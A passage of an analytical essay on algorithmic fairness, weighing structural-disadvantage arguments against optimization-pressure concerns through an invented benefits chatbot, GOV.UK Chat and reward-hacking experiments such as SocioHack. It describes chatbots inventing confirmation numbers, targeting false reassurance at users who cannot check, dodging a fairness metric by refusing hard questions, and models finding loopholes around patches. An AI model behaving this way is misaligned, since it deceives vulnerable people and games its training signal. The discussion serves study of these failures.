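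Structural disadvantage can lead to harmful decisions even when the decision-maker makes no mistake. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) discusses software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit a crime while awaiting trial. Judges often jail people with high scores. Green argues that even if the software were perfectly accurate, it would mark a larger share of Black defendants as high risk, because past and present discrimination has left many Black Americans in conditions that make crime more likely. The courts would in effect punish these defendants for conditions that others had imposed. An auditor who looked only at errors would find nothing wrong.

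Whether refusing a claim compounds an injustice depends partly on the claimant's past. If she writes halting English because she grew up in Norway, no injustice explains her English, and refusing her claim because of it is just a mistake. If she grew up a mile away and writes that way because the city severely underfunded her school, the refusal may well compound an injustice. The chatbot cannot tell the two women apart, and the insurer might not be able to either.

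### Evidence that depends on injustice

Hellman's idea may also condemn too much. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two systems for deciding where to send police patrols. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, this second system scans nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. Violent crime clusters in some minority neighborhoods because of segregation and disinvestment, so both systems send more officers there, and innocent residents face more mistaken stops, searches and shootings. Both systems therefore compound an injustice, but the camera system seems less unfair.

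Unequal error rates don't explain the difference. The police could demand stronger evidence from the historical system until both systems had the same false positive rate, and Loi and colleagues think the cameras would still seem less unfair. They look instead at why each kind of evidence is informative. Evidence $E$ supports an outcome $O$ when the outcome is more likely with the evidence than without it:

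$$\Pr(O \mid E) > \Pr(O \mid \text{not } E).$$

Their counterfactual test is whether $E$ would still be informative about $O$ in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Someone applying it first finds the mechanism connecting $E$ and $O$ and checks whether it is part of a structural injustice. If it is, they imagine a world without that injustice and ask whether $E$ and $O$ would still be connected.

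In the case of the historical records, redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority neighborhoods, led to segregation, underfunded schools and scarce jobs, which led to poverty and crime. Without redlining and segregation, past crime in those neighborhoods would probably be a poor guide to future crime, so the records fail the test. The camera footage passes because a camera would also record whoever stood in front of it in a just society. Some historical records also pass, such as records of thefts at a crowded train station. Pickpockets would probably still work there in a just society, so the records would still help to predict future thefts.

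Failing the test is a reason for caution when the response is a punishment or a burden, but it doesn't make every use of the evidence wrong. Loi and colleagues show this with the example of a scarce drug. Suppose one patient has diabetes, partly because of poverty, and diabetes makes the drug less effective. Another has unstable housing and may miss appointments. The evidence about diabetes passes, because diabetes would make the drug less effective in a just world too. The evidence about housing fails, because with a decent home the second patient would benefit as much as anyone. The hospital should therefore be more reluctant to deny her the drug on that basis, and it would do better to help her get to her appointments. When the response is helpful, failing the test is a reason to use the evidence. For example, if injustice has raised a community's risk of diabetes, there is more reason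 to use that information to offer prevention there.

Nobody can observe the just world that the test requires. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and that we can be fairly confident that postal codes would stop predicting creditworthiness in a society without racial segregation. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue more broadly that many fairness metrics, which measure how far a decision departs from the equalities we would expect in a just world, inherit the well-known problems of designing policy around an ideal society. The counterfactual test avoids some of these problems because it uses the just world to sort evidence and doesn't require anyone to reproduce that world's statistics.

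A harder problem is that the test is pass or fail, while evidence might lose only part of its predictive power in a just world. A city's crime records might lose 70% of theirs and keep the rest. Loi and colleagues say the neighborhood records fail because the records' value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and a great deal of social data would fail by that standard. The test also doesn't account for the size of the harm. If officers shoot an innocent man after a camera alert, he is harmed just as much even if the evidence passed the test.

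### When the same error costs more

The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue in *Disadvantage* (2007) that disadvantages cluster. People with poor health, for example, are also more likely to have insecure work and bad housing. Wolff and de-Shalit call a disadvantage corrosive when it causes others. Suppose the chatbot wrongly refuses two $800 claims for car repairs. One claimant pays from her savings and appeals, while the other can't get to work without the car, loses his job and falls behind on the rent.

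For a group $g$, the expected harm per claim is $H_g = e_g c_g$, where $e_g$ is the rate of wrongful refusals and $c_g$ is the average damage each one does. If wrongful refusals are twice as common in one group as in another and each does three times the damage, the first group's expected harm is six times as high, but a comparison of error rates shows only the factor of two.

The damage also grows when many decisions go against the same person. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) bring together several versions of this concern. Benjamin Eidelson describes a "patterned inequality", in which institutions favor people who are likely to succeed, so existing disadvantages lead to new ones. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman worry that a whole sector will exclude some people because its employers or lenders all use similar software.

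Suppose an applicant is qualified for jobs at five companies, and each company's software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, all five companies reject her with probability $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same software and it makes the same mistake each time, the probability is one in ten. Each company's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no test of a single company's software would reveal the difference.

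Jain and colleagues borrow the term "bottleneck" from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who uses it for a decision point that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access. An error at a severe bottleneck is worse because people have no other way to reach those opportunities. By this standard, a chatbot that settles small claims is less worrying than software that screens applicants for most of an industry, even if the chatbot makes more errors.

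The clustering claim is mostly empirical, so evidence can refute it in a particular case. If the insurer paid small claims right away and later recovered any money paid by mistake, a wrongful refusal might do little extra damage to anyone. The clustering claim also isn't strictly about marginalized groups. A wealthy immigrant with halting English may cope with a refusal more easily than a poor native speaker. Group membership is useful mainly when an insurer doesn't know who has savings, good health or a secure job.

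### Priority to the worse off

Binns (2017) asks whether a fair system should give everyone an equal chance of a benefit or should minimize harm to the least advantaged. People who choose the second option often cite John Rawls, whose difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This is a moral claim about whose harm counts for more, whereas clustering concerns how large the harm is. An evaluator could write the total as

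$$\sum_i w_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the harm to person $i$ and the weight $w_i$ is larger for people who are worse off. If $h_i$ already includes the lost job and the unpaid rent, she shouldn't raise $w_i$ for the same reason, or she will count the clustering twice. She may still raise it if she thinks that equal harms matter more when they happen to people with worse lives.

Someone who thinks that equal harms always count equally will reject this argument. Others accept giving priority to the disadvantaged across society as a whole, but not within a single piece of software. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, points out that Rawls wrote his principles for a society's major institutions, and it isn't obvious how they apply to something as narrow as predicting who will commit another crime. A company could reasonably say that taxes and welfare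 are better tools for helping the poor than its claims software. That answer is weaker when taxes and welfare don't make up for the harm.

Loi and colleagues discuss a principle that the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone proposed for predictive systems. It holds that a system is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Lazar and Stone also think the same disparity matters more when the background injustice is deeper. Someone still has to decide what counts as "disproportionate", but the engineer can use the principle to ask how much accuracy fluent writers would lose for each wrongful refusal he prevents among the others.

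### Failures that nobody counts

The last of the five answers is about evidence. If a group is missing from the test data and from the team that builds the system, the system's failures for that group are less likely to appear in test results or come up in the team's discussions. Green writes that excluding women and minorities from algorithm development produces ideas of fairness that overlook how oppressed groups live.

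Even well-meaning developers can miss a failure because their test includes too few cases from the affected group. Suppose a test of 10,000 claims includes 100 from a particular group, and the chatbot wrongly refuses 2% of claims generally. Four wrongful refusals in the group would suggest that its rate is double the average. But if its true rate were also 2%, a sample of 100 would still contain four or more wrongful refusals about one time in seven. The testers would need many more claims from the group to tell whether its rate is higher.

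Collecting more data to check for disparities usually means recording people's race or other sensitive traits, as Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) note in *Beyond "Fairness"*, which is about AI in education. This can threaten the privacy of the groups who have been most exposed to surveillance. But deleting these traits doesn't rule out discrimination. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (2022) examines proxy discrimination, in which an algorithm has discriminatory effects without any information about race, because other facts about a person stand in for it. A company with no record of its customers' race can't easily find out whether this is happening.

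An auditor could refute the detection claim by oversampling the group, following up on refusals and showing that the system finds and corrects the group's failures as quickly as anyone else's. But if failures are going unseen, a low count is weak evidence that they are rare. Even if the claim is right, it shows only that the count is too low, not that each failure matters more. After a thorough audit, any extra concern would have to come from one of the other four claims.

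### The Black women of General Motors

A lawsuit from the 1970s, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, shows how compounding and detection can work together. Kimberlé Crenshaw, a legal scholar, discussed it in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the article that introduced the term intersectionality. Five Black women challenged General Motors' rule of laying off the newest workers first. The rule did not mention race or sex. But the company had not hired Black women before 1964, so they had little seniority, and when a recession came, all the Black women hired after 1970 lost their jobs.

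The court refused to treat Black women as a group with a claim of their own and considered sex and race separately. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another race discrimination suit against the company. Crenshaw objected that Black women were protected only to the extent that their experience matched that of white women or Black men. She compared their situation to a traffic accident at an intersection, where the cars may have come from any direction or from several at once.

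An invented factory with 1,000 workers shows how completely separate totals can hide a harm.

| Group | Workers | Layoffs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 620 | 140 | 23% |
| Black men | 180 | 20 | 11% |
| White women | 180 | 20 | 11% |
| Black women | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| All men | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| All women | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All white workers | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| All Black workers | 200 | 40 | 20% |

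An auditor who compared men with women and white workers with Black workers would find no disparity, though every Black woman had lost her job. Real totals will rarely balance so exactly, but the total for a much larger group can still hide harm to twenty people if its other members did well.

The case also shows a limit of the counterfactual test. Years of service would indicate experience in a just society too, so seniority might well pass the test, just as diabetes passes as evidence about the drug. But the seniority rule still carried the old exclusion forward. An appeals court later upheld the result because the Supreme Court had by then ruled that genuine seniority systems were lawful even if they preserved the effects of earlier discrimination. The appeals court did not fully accept the first court's reasoning about race and sex.

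Madaio and colleagues write that studies of how algorithms treat people marginalized in more than one way are critical but scarce. They point to a notable exception, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that face analysis systems did especially badly on Black women.

### Which groups should count?

The court in *DeGraffenreid* explained its refusal by warning of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", a concern that still troubles fairness researchers. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone is over 50, disabled or an immigrant, divide a population into $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subgroups. A test of 10,000 people would average about ten per subgroup. If an auditor checked every subgroup at the usual 5% significance level, about 51 would appear to get unusual treatment by chance alone. Some subgroup will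 always have the worst result, so that result isn't by itself a sign of injustice.

So the argument needs a theory of which groups matter. The structural answer is the groups that social institutions have sorted people into and treated differently. The women who sued General Motors, for example, pointed to a hiring record rather than picking a combination of attributes from a list. *Beyond "Fairness"* draws on Black feminist scholarship to describe racism, sexism and other forms of oppression as interlocking systems that ordinary routines sustain. On this view, an auditor should use the institution's history to decide which intersections to test.

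This is a good reply to the court, but it makes the argument depend on a disputed diagnosis of society. It can also miss a group that has no history of mistreatment because a technology has only just created it, such as people whose voices a new telephone system cannot process. An auditor who tests only groups with a known history will find these people late, if at all. Searching all 1,024 groups may find them sooner, but the auditor will then need fresh data to separate the real failures from the 51 false ones.

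### Equality by making people worse off

A disparity can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. In the earlier clinic example, the model missed a fifth of the ill people in group A and half of those in group B. The clinic could equalize these rates by ignoring enough warning signs in group A to miss half of the ill people there too. It would then miss 150 more ill people for every 1,000 patients in group A, and nobody in group B would be better off.

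Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many current fairness measures are open to it, because researchers usually define fairness as a smaller gap between groups with as little loss of accuracy as possible. A method can meet that definition by making every group worse off. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give a starker case. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, and there are only forty units. If each person got four units, everyone would die, while an unequal division could save eight.

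Whether leveling down happens depends partly on whether the system can use group membership in its decisions. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, analyze yes-or-no decisions mathematically, setting aside errors that come from small samples or a particular training method. They prove that if the system can use group membership, a fairness constraint never makes the disadvantaged group worse off and never makes the advantaged group better off. If it cannot, the result depends on the data, and a constraint can make both groups better off or both worse off. For example, a lender who knows each applicant's group can lower the approval threshold for one group only, while a lender who doesn't must change how it treats features that members of both groups share, so a change made for one group also affects the other. Privacy rules and bans on using race can therefore make leveling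 down possible, even though they exist partly to protect the disadvantaged.

Some egalitarians accept the objection's premise but keep their view. Hertweck and colleagues cite G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, who hold that justice can require equality even when it levels down, though other values may outweigh it in practice. Most people who want to focus on worst cases don't need to accept that position. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose "levelling up", in which a system must reach a minimum acceptable rate for every group. The clinic might require the model to catch at least 80% of ill people in each group, which would help group B without changing the results for group A. It would probably also cause more false alarms in group B, and someone would have to decide whether the extra diagnoses justified them.

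Leveling down is thus a serious objection to the view that a disparity is itself the harm. It is a much weaker objection to giving priority to the worse off, since leveling down does nothing for them. The compounding claim also withstands the objection, because the harm it describes is what a decision does to people, not the gap between them.

### Harm outside recognized groups

In 2015, American prosecutors charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with fixing prices. He and other sellers had agreed to use a particular pricing algorithm to keep prices high. Michelson uses the case to introduce a newer worry, that pricing algorithms could learn to do this without anyone agreeing to it. Every customer would then pay too much, so comparing groups might show no difference. Michelson calls this a noncomparative harm, because people are worse off than they should be, whether or not anyone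 else does better.

A small number of people can also suffer badly without sharing any trait that society recognizes. If one company's screening software dominates an industry and can't read a certain résumé format, the people who use that format may be unable to find work. They might be rich or poor, and of any race, so an audit by race and sex would probably miss them.

Hertweck and colleagues partly answer this objection. They argue that most theories of justice concern what individuals should get, and that real systems always depart from the ideal to some extent. Comparing groups is a practical way to check whether those departures fall systematically on the same kinds of people. Finding no difference between groups therefore doesn't show that every individual got what they should, so auditors also need to check how far individual outcomes fall short.

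The clustering claim covers the applicants with unusual résumés, since each rejection adds to the damage from the last. The priority claim covers the applicants who end up among the worst off. The compounding claim covers them only if an earlier injustice explains the format of their résumés. None of these claims applies well to high prices for everyone, except that poor customers lose more from paying the same extra dollar. People who want to prevent such harms need a more general reason, such as the total amount of harm.

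### Changing what happens after a decision

Green responds to the disputes about fairness metrics by looking beyond the decision itself. He calls the standard approach formal fairness, because it counts a procedure as fair as long as it treats people properly at the moment of choice. His example is a college that admits students strictly by grades and test scores. It treats applicants with the same record alike but reproduces the inequalities of the schools they came from. Judging what he calls substantive fairness means asking whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he thinks the standard metrics are appropriate.

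If the answer to either question is yes, Green recommends two kinds of reform. One reduces the disparity before people face the decision, for instance through better schools or affordable housing. The other reduces what people lose when a decision goes against them. Before trial, this could mean jailing fewer defendants whatever their scores, or offering support to those who score high. Algorithms might still help, for example by finding people whose criminal records the state could clear.

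This answers the leveling-down objection fairly well, because lowering the stakes for people who get a bad decision doesn't require making the decision worse for anyone else. Calibration and equal error rates, the two standards in the clinic example, still conflict as long as the groups differ and the predictions are imperfect, but the conflict does less harm if nobody goes to jail because of it. At the insurer, a staffed telephone line for appeals might help claimants who speak limited English more than another month of adjusting the chatbot.

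The weakness is that many of these reforms are slow and outside a developer's control. The engineer can ask for a telephone line, but he can't fund the schools. If the company refuses to pay for the line and still wants to release the chatbot next month, he still has to choose which errors to reduce first, and substantive fairness gives him little help with that choice.

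## Which failures each argument selects

An engineer with a month left before release can't fix every error, and which ones she leaves depends on which of the two arguments she follows. In an invented example, a welfare agency runs a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim and which changes they must report. Users rate each conversation from one to five stars, and the developers keep training the chatbot to raise the average rating. One user in ten is disabled, and disabled users have less savings and fewer places to turn for help than the other users.

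### Four faults in a benefits chatbot

About once in 100,000 conversations, the chatbot makes up a confirmation number and tells the user that her claim has gone through. Users nearly always give these conversations five stars. The chatbot gives disabled users more wrong answers than other users, because the developers had few examples of questions about disability benefits. When people ask whether they must report a change, such as a partner moving in, it sometimes wrongly reassures them that they don't have to. A software bug occasionally makes it quote last year's payment rates, regardless of who is asking.

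| | Falls mainly on a marginalized group | Could happen to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings favors it | Wrong reassurance for users who cannot check it | Made-up confirmation numbers |
| Nothing searches for it | More wrong answers for disabled users | Last year's payment rates |

Someone worried about optimization pressure would start with the confirmation numbers and the reassurance, since more training on ratings will probably produce more of both. Someone worried about structural disadvantage would start with the disabled users' wrong answers and the reassurance. Neither concern gives a special reason to worry about the old payment rates, which deserve as much attention as their frequency and harm would ordinarily warrant.

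The reassurance is on both lists, and training on ratings could concentrate it on vulnerable users without anyone intending it. Suppose the honest answer, that the user must report her partner and will probably lose some money, gets three stars from everybody. The false reassurance gets five stars from users who can't check it and one star from users who have an adviser or can work through the rules themselves. If a tenth of users can't check, giving everyone the false answer would earn an average of 1.4 stars, so training would discourage it. But if the chatbot can tell from the conversation who is unlikely to check, it can give the false answer only to them and the honest answer to everyone else, for an average of 3.2. Researchers have run experiments to see whether models learn to target users this way.

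Real chatbots also give wrong reassurance. In May 2026 the British government officially launched GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant that answers questions about benefits, tax and visas. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, asked it whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter heating payment. The chatbot confidently answered no, according to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). But the rule depends on total income, so someone whose other income took them over £35,000 might have to repay. The answer then suggested checking and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG thinks some people would stop at the first line. There is no sign that training on ratings caused this answer, but users who can't check are exposed to errors like this one whatever the cause.

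### What the disparity costs

The invented chatbot's overall error rate is 2%, which sounds good. It combines a rate of 1.2% for the 90% of users who aren't disabled with a rate of 9.2% for the 10% who are:

$$0.9 \times 1.2\% + 0.1 \times 9.2\% = 2\%.$$

Suppose an error does an average of one unit of damage to a user who isn't disabled and three units to a disabled user, because disadvantages cluster and a missed payment is more likely to end in unpaid rent.

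| Per 10,000 users | Not disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 108 | 92 |
| Total loss | 108 | 276 |
| Expected loss per user | 0.012 | 0.276 |

A disabled user's expected loss is 23 times as high as another user's. A comparison of error rates would show a ratio of only about 7.7, and the average would not show the disparity at all. Halving the error rate for disabled users would prevent 46 errors and 138 units of loss, which is more loss than the developers would prevent by eliminating every error for everyone else. That result holds only if an error causes a disabled user more than about 2.35 times as much loss as it causes another user, so a real agency would need to measure this ratio rather than assume it is three.

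According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the chatbot reached 90% accuracy across all topics, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. The standard is fairly strict, since many of the answers marked inaccurate addressed part of the question. But the agency gives no figures by type of user. An average of 90% could mean that every user gets wrong answers 10% of the time, or that nine users in ten get them 5% of the time and the tenth gets them 55% of the time.

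### Taking away the optimizer

Suppose the developers of the invented chatbot had never trained it on ratings, nothing else had selected its answers, and no users were trading tricks. The rate of made-up confirmation numbers would stay at one in 100,000 conversations, so about ten people would get one in a month with a million conversations. Those ten people deserve help, but we would no longer have a reason to expect thousands more. Much of the wrong reassurance would also disappear, leaving the accidental cases. Disabled users would still get wrong answers 9.2% of the time, because the ratings didn't cause that problem, and the bug would still be there.

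A low failure rate in ordinary use is most of what anyone needs to know when no optimizer is at work, but it isn't reassuring when there is one. Shlegeris adds in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that even with an optimizer, a critic could still argue that the bad actions don't exist or are too hard to find.

The test should compare the chatbot with a version that never trained on ratings, because stopping the training today would not undo what the chatbot has already learned. A disparity can also depend on optimization indirectly. A score that counted disabled users' errors more heavily might well shrink the gap, even though the present score didn't create it.

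### Moving the errors to left-handed users

Now suppose the error rates stay the same, but the tenth of users with the 9.2% rate are left-handed instead of disabled. How the chatbot could know this doesn't matter, and left-handed people stand in here for a group with no history of disadvantage, which is nearly true of them. The confirmation numbers are just as worrying, because training would still direct wrong reassurance at people who can't check it.

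The case against the disparity is weaker for left-handed users. They have ordinary savings, so they lose one unit from an error rather than three, and the ratio of expected losses falls from 23 to 7.7. The errors they face don't stem from an earlier wrong, so the chatbot isn't compounding an injustice. They would probably complain as readily as anyone else, so the agency would likely hear about the problem.

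A ratio of 7.7 is still a serious fault. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* considers an employer who always rejects left-handed applicants. The rejections are arbitrary, but the chapter reserves special concern for traits that limit people's opportunities across society, as race and gender have. Handedness would become such a trait if it did the same, and a benefits chatbot could contribute to that if people had no other way to claim.

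Lazar and Stone would also consider the same gap worse for disabled users because they face deeper background injustice. A conference handout for their paper, *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), adds that a gap is worse if the developers could have avoided it, and worse if a powerful institution such as a state backs the model. Disability benefits may have such complicated rules that even a well-built chatbot would make more errors about them, in which case part of the gap would be unavoidable and count for less. But the welfare agency is powerful and its developers could have collected more examples, both of which make the gap worse.

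The agency could also separate the reasons for the same group by repaying every loss within a day. An error might then harm a disabled user no more than anyone else, and the ratio would again be 7.7. Anyone who still worried more about disabled users than about left-handed ones would have to justify this by compounding injustice or by priority to the worse off.

### Searching for the worst-served group

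It would be convenient if the group that a system serves worst were always a disadvantaged one, because an auditor could then find it by search and skip the arguments about history. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, developed such a search. It works as a game between two algorithms. The Learner trains a model to make few errors. The Auditor looks through a very large collection of subgroups, defined by sensitive traits such as race and income, for the one with the largest gap in false positive rates. If the gap is above a tolerance $\gamma$, the Learner adds a penalty for it and trains again. The Auditor scores a subgroup $g$ as

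$$\alpha_g \, |r - r_g|,$$

where $r$ is the overall false positive rate, $r_g$ is the subgroup's rate, and $\alpha_g$ is the share of all cases that are true noes from the subgroup.

The same formula can be applied to the benefits chatbot using ordinary error rates and shares of users. Disabled users score 0.1 × 7.2% = 0.72%. All other users score 0.9 × 0.8%, which is also 0.72%. A group and everyone outside it always get the same score, because the formula measures distance from the average in either direction. The formula also gives large groups more weight. If 1% of users got wrong answers half the time, they would score only 0.48%, even though the chatbot would serve them far worse than it serves disabled users. Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can reliably measure the error rate of a very small group.

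Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), tried the method on a model that predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. In one experiment, they defined subgroups only by the shares of white and Black residents, so that they could check a fine grid of subgroups directly. Before any correction, the model wrongly labeled communities as violent much more often if they had many white residents and relatively few Black residents. By the seventh round of correction, mostly Black communities had the higher false positive rate, and by the thirteenth, mostly white communities had it again. After about 1,300 rounds, the largest score had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028.

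So the statistically worst-off communities in this case were not the ones that most people would call socially disadvantaged. Someone who argues from structural disadvantage could still put the Black communities first. If a false label leads to more police stops, and those stops do three times as much damage in a Black neighborhood, the false positive rate in white communities would have to be more than three times as high for their expected loss to be larger. This argument depends on how much harm a false label does in each community, which the Auditor has no information about.

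The chest X-ray study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, found a similar mismatch. The subgroups its search discovered were most strongly linked to how staff took the image, such as from the front or the side, and had only limited links to patients' demographics. Among the groups already in the records, Black patients showed the largest disparity. The model caught 60% of their enlarged hearts, compared with 47% for all patients, but it correctly cleared only 89% of Black patients without the condition, compared with 94% of all patients without it. Whether Black patients were worse off depends on whether a missed illness or a false alarm does more harm.

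### Evidence, remedies and when to stop

If testers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations with the benefits chatbot, they would expect about 9 wrong answers among 100 disabled users and 11 among the other 900, so the disparity would be easy to see. They would have about a 1% chance of seeing a made-up confirmation number. But if a tester searched for one and found that it had earned five stars, that single case would show that the exploit exists and that ratings can reward it. A single wrong answer to a disabled user would show very little, because other users get wrong answers too.

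In GOV.UK Chat's pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, and all of them failed. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, 508 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the success rate for casual attempts is probably below 0.6%. Determined attackers, who learn from their failures, might do better. The Government Digital Service also found that users were more satisfied when testers simulated faster answers. The Service puts accuracy ahead of speed, but a developer who trained on user satisfaction could raise the score by speeding up answers without correcting any of them.

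Measuring rates by group is harder when a service doesn't record who its users are. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution with 22,066 questions about British public services. Each question comes with an imaginary person's age, education, income, region and level of digital skill, so a tester could compare a model's errors across these groups. A language model wrote the questions, so they can only approximate what real people ask, and the benchmark can't measure the harm that follows from a wrong answer, such as losing a home. Majithia and colleagues warn that misinformation could do severe harm that is "likely invisible". They also found that the 11 models they tested rarely declined to answer, which leaves users who can't check an answer with no warning that it may be wrong.

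The natural remedy for the made-up confirmation numbers is to change what training rewards, for example by checking a week later whether the claim exists, or to apply less optimization pressure. Neither would do much for disabled users, who would benefit more from better examples in the training data, simpler benefit rules, a person to call and compensation when wrong advice costs them money. Compensation would reduce the harm from false confirmations, but training would still reward them. In Britain, LITRG reminds users that taxpayers remain responsible for following the rules and suggests taking screenshots of the chatbot's answers. Handing users over to human advisers is still a longer-term plan.

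A remedy for a disparity can also become a new proxy. If the developers penalize the gap in error rates, training might close it by making the chatbot decline disabled users' hardest questions, since a refusal doesn't count as an error. The measured gap would shrink, but those users would still miss their payments. Fairness auditors would therefore need to count refusals too. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and the Government Digital Service doesn't report who asked the other 12%.

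The people in charge can choose how much disparity to tolerate and stop reducing it when they reach that level. On the crime data, Kearns and colleagues could cut the largest score from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the model's error rose from 12% to 16%. Beyond that, each further reduction required giving up more accuracy. Kearns and colleagues let policymakers, experts and other stakeholders decide where to stop. Under Lazar and Stone's principle, those people would keep reducing the disparity until the loss to advantaged groups became disproportionate.

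A tolerance is less useful for an exploit, because an exploit that is rare enough to accept today may become common with more training. The insurer's first engineer had a better rule, which was to stop when a harder search finds nothing. Fairness audits that rely on search have a similar difficulty. Kearns and colleagues' usual Auditor uses a heuristic that can miss the worst subgroup, so the gap it finds is only a lower bound on the largest gap.

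### Prediction, weight and a limited budget

The two arguments mostly answer different questions. Optimization pressure is mainly a reason to predict that certain failures will happen. Structural disadvantage is mainly a reason to give some people's failures more weight. Both can go into the same sum,

$$\sum_{f,g} p_{f,g}\, c_{f,g}\, w_g,$$

where $p_{f,g}$ is how often failure $f$ happens to group $g$, $c_{f,g}$ is the damage it does each time, and $w_g$ is any extra priority for people who are worse off. Optimization pressure changes $p$, clustering raises $c$, and priority to the worse off raises $w$. Compounding injustice may not fit into the sum at all, if it is wrong for reasons other than the damage it does.

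The division isn't perfect. Lazar and Stone also predict that systems will work worse for disadvantaged groups, because designers treat advantaged people's experience as normal in everything from camera sensors to the census. Alignment researchers who worry about catastrophe care about $c$ as well as $p$. The two arguments are compatible, and for some failures they reinforce each other. In the case of the wrong reassurance, training raises $p$ for the same users whose $c$ is high.

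The two failures do compete for the engineer's time. Suppose she has a month either to bring disabled users' error rate down to 1.2% or to remove the made-up confirmation numbers. With a million users a month, the first project would prevent 100,000 × 0.08 × 3 = 24,000 units of loss each month. The confirmation numbers currently reach about ten people a month. At an average loss of five units per person, that is only 50 units. But if the next round of training spread them to one conversation in a hundred, they would cause 50,000 units of loss. If she counts only a single month's losses, she should work on the confirmation numbers only if she thinks the chance of that spread is above about 48%.

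The threshold rises to about 77% if she counts disabled users' losses double and false confirmations also harm them three times as much as other users. Good monitoring could make agreement about weights unnecessary. If the agency could spot the spread and restore the old version within a week, the loss would be about 12,500 units, and the disabled users' wrong answers should come first even if the spread were certain. If the agency can postpone the next round of training without much harm, it should do that and let her spend the month on disability benefits.

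## Training experiments in which exploits are blocked

Instead of spending a month working on the made-up confirmation numbers, the benefits agency could add a penalty for them to the training score and carry on as before. That would be enough only if the model didn't learn to do something similar instead, such as inventing an appointment with an adviser. In 2026, several research groups tried this kind of patch on real models. They trained the models until exploits emerged, blocked some of them, and kept training.

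The Arbital argument applies only when a system searches for high scores, the domain has too many possibilities to list, and the goal is not exactly specified. The experiments meet these conditions to different degrees, and patches held mainly in those where a condition was missing.

### Patching simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems for areas such as airline tickets, drug patents and credit cards. A language model reads the rules and a list of what earns points, then writes a plan in ordinary prose. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model translates the plan into actions, works out the consequences and adds up the points. In the airline system, for example, a traveler gets one point for each dollar saved and fifty for arriving.

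Thirty-two of the systems are real regulations that authorities or companies later amended to close loopholes. Liu and colleagues removed the amendments, trained the model on the older rules and checked how many of the closed loopholes it rediscovered. After each round, they turned every loophole the model had used successfully into a written patch and added it to the rules. A plan that violates a patch receives no reward. Any other valid plan receives a fixed reward, which is larger if the plan beats the best score so far, plus a bonus for its rank among the plans in its batch. Because the bonus depends on rank, training can usually reinforce some plans even when all the remaining ones score badly.

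Training recovered 61.25% of the historical loopholes. Liu and colleagues compared it with three searches that were allowed the same number of plans but never changed the model's weights. One drew all its plans in a single pass, with no patches. Another repeatedly prompted the model with the growing list of patches. The third, an evolutionary search, used a language model to combine and alter earlier candidates.

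| Share of known loopholes found | Historical | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with patches | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Single pass, no patches | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting, with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

The single pass found more than half of the historical loopholes although nothing had been blocked, so a large part of the 61.25% probably reflects what the model could already do. Repeated prompting is the better comparison because the model also faced a growing list of patches there. Without weight updates, it kept writing plans similar to its first and found 42.81% of the loopholes, whereas with updates it kept moving to loopholes that the patches didn't cover.

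### Planted loopholes and remembered ones

Training did less well in the other two columns of the table. A language model wrote 20 realistic systems around known types of loophole, people edited them, and the model then rewrote them as fiction set in invented worlds. Training came a close second on the realistic systems and did 8.5 percentage points worse than the single pass on the fictional ones.

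Liu and colleagues' explanation is that each planted system concentrates its weakness in one place, so a search that finds the intended loophole has few others left to find, while a search of real regulations keeps finding more. If this explanation is right, the result fits the Arbital argument, which applies only to rich domains.

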